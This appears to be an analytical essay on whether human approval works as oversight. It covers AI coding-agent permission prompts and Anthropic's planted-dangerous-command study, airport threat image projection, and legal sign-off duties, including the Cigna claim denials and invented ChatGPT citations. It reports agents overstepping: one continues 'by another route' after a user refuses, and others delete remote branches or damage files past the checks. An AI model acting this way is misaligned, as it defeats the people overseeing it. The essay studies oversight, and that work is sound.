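Other prompts tell the user too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, actions went ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains, so even a programmer couldn't tell from that line which files it would delete.

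Refusing a request can also take more effort than approving it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust.

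*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests more informative uses of the log. An employer could check whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. Either would be a reason to look closer, though practised reviewers also get faster. Mitchell and colleagues worry about developers who treat approvals as a measure of success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals could produce agents whose plans are easy to skim but hard to check.

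### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely, but the log can't show why the rates differ.

Plans may give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file edits are the most informative, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives very little information. Users probably also see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less time to get used to approving them. A bad plan can waste an hour of the user's time, so users have a selfish reason to read it. Some rejections may also be unrelated to safety, because turning down a plan is a natural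 way to ask for something different.

Plans also contain more to disagree with. If a plan involves 16 separate choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. The whole gap could therefore arise even if users thought no harder about each choice in a plan than about a command.

To compare scrutiny fairly, researchers could plant the same error in both places, such as deleting a folder that the user needs, and count how often people notice it. Even if people read plans carefully, they would not necessarily know what the agent will do, since it can depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

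### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a planted-error test on command approvals. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. They knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

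The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people helped least where the software failed. Perhaps some commands were harder to recognise as dangerous.

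Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate did not change. The difference between early and late commands looks like habituation or fatigue among the testers, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it wasn't, people who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing the command, and they would have done worse wherever it appeared.

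The low catch rate at the start matters more than the later decline. Five out of six testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before they had much time to get tired. Rest breaks might prevent the decline but would not prevent these early misses. Testers may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their own work, not understood the command, or seen no reason to care.

The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment. On the cost-benefit account, programmers would check more carefully in their own projects. But knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made the testers more careful than usual, and deadlines could make programmers at work less careful. The rate for working programmers could be well above or below 13.6%.

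The planted commands may also have been easier to spot than real mistakes. According to Anthropic's earlier article, when an agent oversteps, its action usually looks like reasonable problem-solving. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and it deletes branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local copies. A reviewer would need to remember the user's request to see that the command is dangerous.

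The study doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it can't show whether they became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just more willing to approve commands. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early on, which is about how often real users refuse prompts. With 17% of dangerous commands refused, their d', a measure of how well they told the two kinds apart, would be 0.93. If they later refused 5% of dangerous commands and 0.5% of safe ones, d' would still be 0.93. If they refused the same 5% of dangerous commands but still refused 3% of safe ones, d' would fall to 0.24.

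### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The company also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

The study is good evidence that the check stops obviously dangerous commands more often than people who click through prompts do, but it did not test people who review carefully. The earlier article says switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and the August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable, but only about one tester in seven refused when shown an ordinary prompt, so these changes need a better kind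 of review than a yes-or-no prompt.

The check has also done less well on real mistakes. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had really overstepped. Some of those cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people are known to have caught some of these mistakes. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because agents could do damage through file edits that the check did not examine.

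Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the tester study, this comparison covers people's own projects. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

### False weapons in real luggage

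Airports have planted errors in routine work for decades. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the weapon was planted. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the planted weapon removed. The software usually inserts a picture into 1% to 4% of bag images and records each hit and miss.

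The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) says in *Threat Image Projection* that the pictures keep its officers "focused and attentive". Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many such pictures must retrain and pass an exam before they go back to screening. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these screeners therefore have a personal stake in catching planted weapons.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared screeners' scores on these images with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted images,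 so the scores overstate how well they would do against a real smuggler.

One reason is that some planted images are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images. They judged about a third unrealistic, either because the weapon looked wrongly placed or because no terrorist would put it there, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

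Judging one person's performance takes many planted images. In Buser and colleagues' data, about 100 per screener were enough for a rough comparison at first, but the number reached 189 as scores rose and screeners became harder to tell apart. When scores affect someone's job, the researchers recommend greater precision. That would have taken 159 to 324 images in six months, or 357 to 728 for the level they consider ideal. Organisations also need to use the results. The US Government Accountability Office recommended that the TSA collect complete data from its airports and analyse them nationally (GAO, 2016).

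These studies show that planted images can measure detection, but not that they improve it. Neither study compared screeners who saw planted images with screeners who didn't. Scores at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, but training, experience or learning to recognise the stored pictures could explain the rise. The system didn't record false alarms separately from bags that screeners stopped for other reasons, such as too much liquid, so nobody could calculate d'.

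### Why people miss rare targets

The case for planting weapons depends on the finding that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a Boston hospital by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

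| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists were more willing to report cancer when it was common. They may also have been better at recognising it, since d' works out at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were waiting for results. People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects and deciding sooner that nothing is there (*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*).

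The kind of target matters too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches in a phone game about baggage screening. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that players found the 30 rarest items 27% of the time, but 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags. Half of the searches contained a target, so players had plenty of practice at finding things in general. In a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues, frequently showing people one tool helped them find a rarer tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle did not help them find a gun.

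Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and a second searcher, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In a later study, newly trained airport screeners looked at five sets of bags, with many weapons only in the fourth. They were better at detecting weapons in that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

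Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that d' also rose in the screener study, but other experiments found the effect of a burst faded within a few dozen trials, so they tried planting targets continuously. Their participants, mostly students, searched images for a simulated tumour that was present 4% of the time, and planted tumours raised that to 44%. Participants caught more tumours than pairs of searchers working without planted ones, but false alarms nearly tripled and d' stayed about the same. When the targets were easier to recognise, there was weak evidence that d' improved.

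### Planting errors for people who review AI

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss one a break, a different task or more training. They did not test this proposal. Anthropic's study shows that such a test can reveal inattention, but each tester received only one planted command, so the study can't show whether repeated tests would make people more attentive.

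Research on rare targets suggests that planting commands that delete everything might help a programmer notice other destructive commands, but probably not one that quietly sends a password to an outside server. Chen and Howe's results suggest that planted errors could help reviewers tell errors from correct output when the errors are easy to recognise, but could mostly add false alarms when they are ambiguous. Employers should therefore plant several kinds of realistic errors, along with unusual but safe commands to check whether reviewers refuse those too.

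Each reviewer sees few tests, which limits what the results can show. A programmer who sees 100 prompts a day, with planted commands at the airport rate of about 3%, would take nearly seven working weeks to see 100 planted commands. Combining results within teams might allow teams to be compared sooner, but the results would be a weak basis for judging one person. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this testing is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. A reviewer who loses pay for missing a planted command but not for raising a false alarm will learn to refuse anything odd.

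Another way to make errors less rare is to show reviewers fewer safe requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending more actions for human approval can make the system less safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and an automated check flags 89% of dangerous commands and 0.4% of safe ones. If reviewers saw only the flagged commands, they would see about 490 out of 100,000, and 18% of those would be dangerous instead of 0.1%. They would not see the 11 dangerous commands that the check missed. But in Anthropic's study, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the check, so reviewers who saw every command would have missed most of those 11 too, unless they were unusually careful.

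## Legal duties and case reports: when a human must sign off

A software company can decide for itself whether a person must approve an AI agent's commands, but the law often requires a human to take part when software helps decide who gets a job, a loan or an insurance payment. Regulators and courts then face the same problem that hospitals have with checklists, because a signature doesn't show whether the signer looked at the case.

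### What the law asks of a reviewer

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable the overseer to stay aware of automation bias.

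These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they question how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness. They also argue that the Act divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. The supplier has to make awareness possible, but the employer sets the caseload and the deadlines. (The Act separately tells employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.)

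In the chatbot experiment with the barking dog, warnings about particular messages significantly reduced how often people followed manipulative advice, but a general briefing beforehand did not. This suggests that a supplier who tried to meet the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual would achieve little.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. Separate verification matters because a second officer who has heard the first officer's conclusion is no longer checking independently. When nurses in a children's hospital had to double-check doses, they nearly always gave the second nurse the answer first.

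Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can therefore avoid the restriction by involving a human, which gives it a reason to involve one as little as possible.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that the human's role must be more than a "token gesture", and from the British regulator that a decision still counts as automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. The European guidance asks for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision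 as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling.

None of these provisions covers how many wrong decisions the reviewers catch. The European guidance comes closest to requiring evidence, since organisations following it record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. But that record describes the procedure, and a firm with inattentive reviewers could fill it in truthfully. A regulator could also ask how often reviewers overrule the software, but a low figure would be as ambiguous as a high approval rate for a coding agent's commands.

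### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. The first is that, on the available evidence, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The second is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, requiring their review makes a faulty system look safe without making it safer. Agencies then adopt tools they might otherwise have had to reject, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Meyer and Rowan described organisations that adopt procedures for the sake of legitimacy. In Green's account, such procedures also help bring harmful tools into use.

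Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight. The public would review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead. Agencies could still use human review, but they couldn't assume that it works.

An article in The Parliament Magazine lists cases in which human oversight worked. Drivers have taken over from autonomous cars that were getting into danger, child welfare experts have corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and chatbot users have spotted factual errors. These people all seem to have had information that didn't come from the machine. The driver can see the road, and the chatbot user may already know the answer. The driver can also act at once and has a strong personal reason to.

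Many official reviewers are in a worse position. Green told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Airport screeners, who have training, feedback and a personal stake, caught 79% of real prohibited items in covert tests, so it is too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But this evidence supports only policies that also guarantee reviewers time, authority and access to the file.

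The magazine article isn't very optimistic either. Its writers ran an experiment in which people didn't learn to ignore an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight, which is close to what Green asks of agencies.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's own research centre ran such a test, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. Recruiters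 earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums, and lenders earned more if theirs had repaid more.

Some participants worked alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

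| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Favoured Germans |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. This raises a concern for Article 14 because the overseers had been warned about the problem before they started, yet the discriminatory advice still changed whom they chose.

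But participants often went against the AI's grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. A reminder about automation bias therefore addresses a different problem from the one these participants had.

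The EU Policy Lab (2025) goes a little too far in taking the experiment to suggest that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Participants followed the generic AI so loosely that their choices probably favoured men less than the AI's own choices would have. They seem to have diluted its bias with their own preferences and a good deal of noise, rather than finding the unfair recommendations and rejecting them.

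The incentives also matter, because the experiment paid people for picking applicants who performed well, and nobody lost money by discriminating. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The experiment gave them neither, so it can't show what overseers would do with both.

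### Insurance denials signed in batches

In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its software, PxDx, checked the procedure on a bill against the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who described getting through 50 claims in ten seconds.

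Doctors could have reviewed some claims carefully and still averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, but not many. If a proper review takes one minute and, as that doctor's account implies, a batch denial takes a fifth of a second per claim, they could have properly reviewed only about one claim in 60. Cigna would have needed about 15 doctors working full time for those two months to give every claim a minute. One medical director alone had denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 2,000 hours at a minute each.

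Careful review would also have cost Cigna more than the denials saved. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process.

Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and leads to denials of less than 1% of all claims. Patients have already had the treatment when their claims are checked, and their doctors can appeal or resubmit the bill with a corrected code. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes, without using algorithms or AI, and that medical directors review the claims that don't match. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual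 errors'* adds that a physician reviews these unmatched claims individually, receiving no more than 50 at a time.

Most of this concerns claims that Cigna paid, but the dispute is about claims it refused. Cigna's better argument is that matching codes needs no medical judgement, so a doctor's attention would add little. That may be true of many bills, but Cigna's letters told patients, over a doctor's signature, that a test was not medically necessary. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one about a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Few patients go that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal, so most wrong denials would never be discovered.

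Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would decide, because doctors used PxDx. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), because letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the insurance plan. The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even be overseeing the algorithm.

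This is unusually direct language about hollow sign-off, but the judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true. The ruling also went against the patients on several points. Three of the six, including the one the case is named after, had not had their claims denied through PxDx. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the federal law on workplace benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026, when the two sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that arguments over whether it can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

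### Lawyers who signed for invented cases

Rule 11 of the US federal court rules has long applied to lawyers who sign filings. By signing, a lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the filing's legal arguments have a basis in law. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief, and several of the court decisions he cited from it did not exist. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, but the colleague hadn't read the decisions. Both lawyers stood by the citations even after the airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

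The signature was supposed to guarantee that the signer had checked the cited cases, which would have taken minutes. The signer faced a personal penalty for getting it wrong and knew that an opponent would read the brief. On the cost-benefit account, this should have made checking worthwhile unless the signer thought the chance of an invented case was practically zero, which was a reasonable assumption about a colleague's research before 2023.

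Some judges responded by requiring another signature. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers in 2023 to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case. They had to promise either that they would not use generative AI to draft any filing or that a human would check whatever it drafted against a reliable legal source. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule for its own cases, then decided in 2024 not to adopt it.

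A lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases can learn it from a certificate like this, but the certificate is much less useful to one who already knows and is in a hurry. Lawyers also sign it before writing the brief, so it records an intention. The Boston doctors' "will monitor as recommended" was also an intention, and they followed through in only 36% of the overrides that researchers checked.

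No published study appears to show that certificates have reduced invented citations. Counting the known cases wouldn't show whether they have, because the count leaves out false citations that lawyers find and delete, and a court that asks about AI may also look harder for mistakes. The cases prove that people sign for work they haven't checked, but not how often. They also can't be compared with the insurance denials, because anyone can look up a court decision but few patients can see how a doctor reviewed their claim.

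But courts could find out more easily than almost any other institution that relies on signatures, because they keep every filing and software can check whether each cited decision exists. Researchers could compare judges who require a certificate with judges in the same district who don't, counting the invented citations in every brief filed with each group before and after the requirement began.
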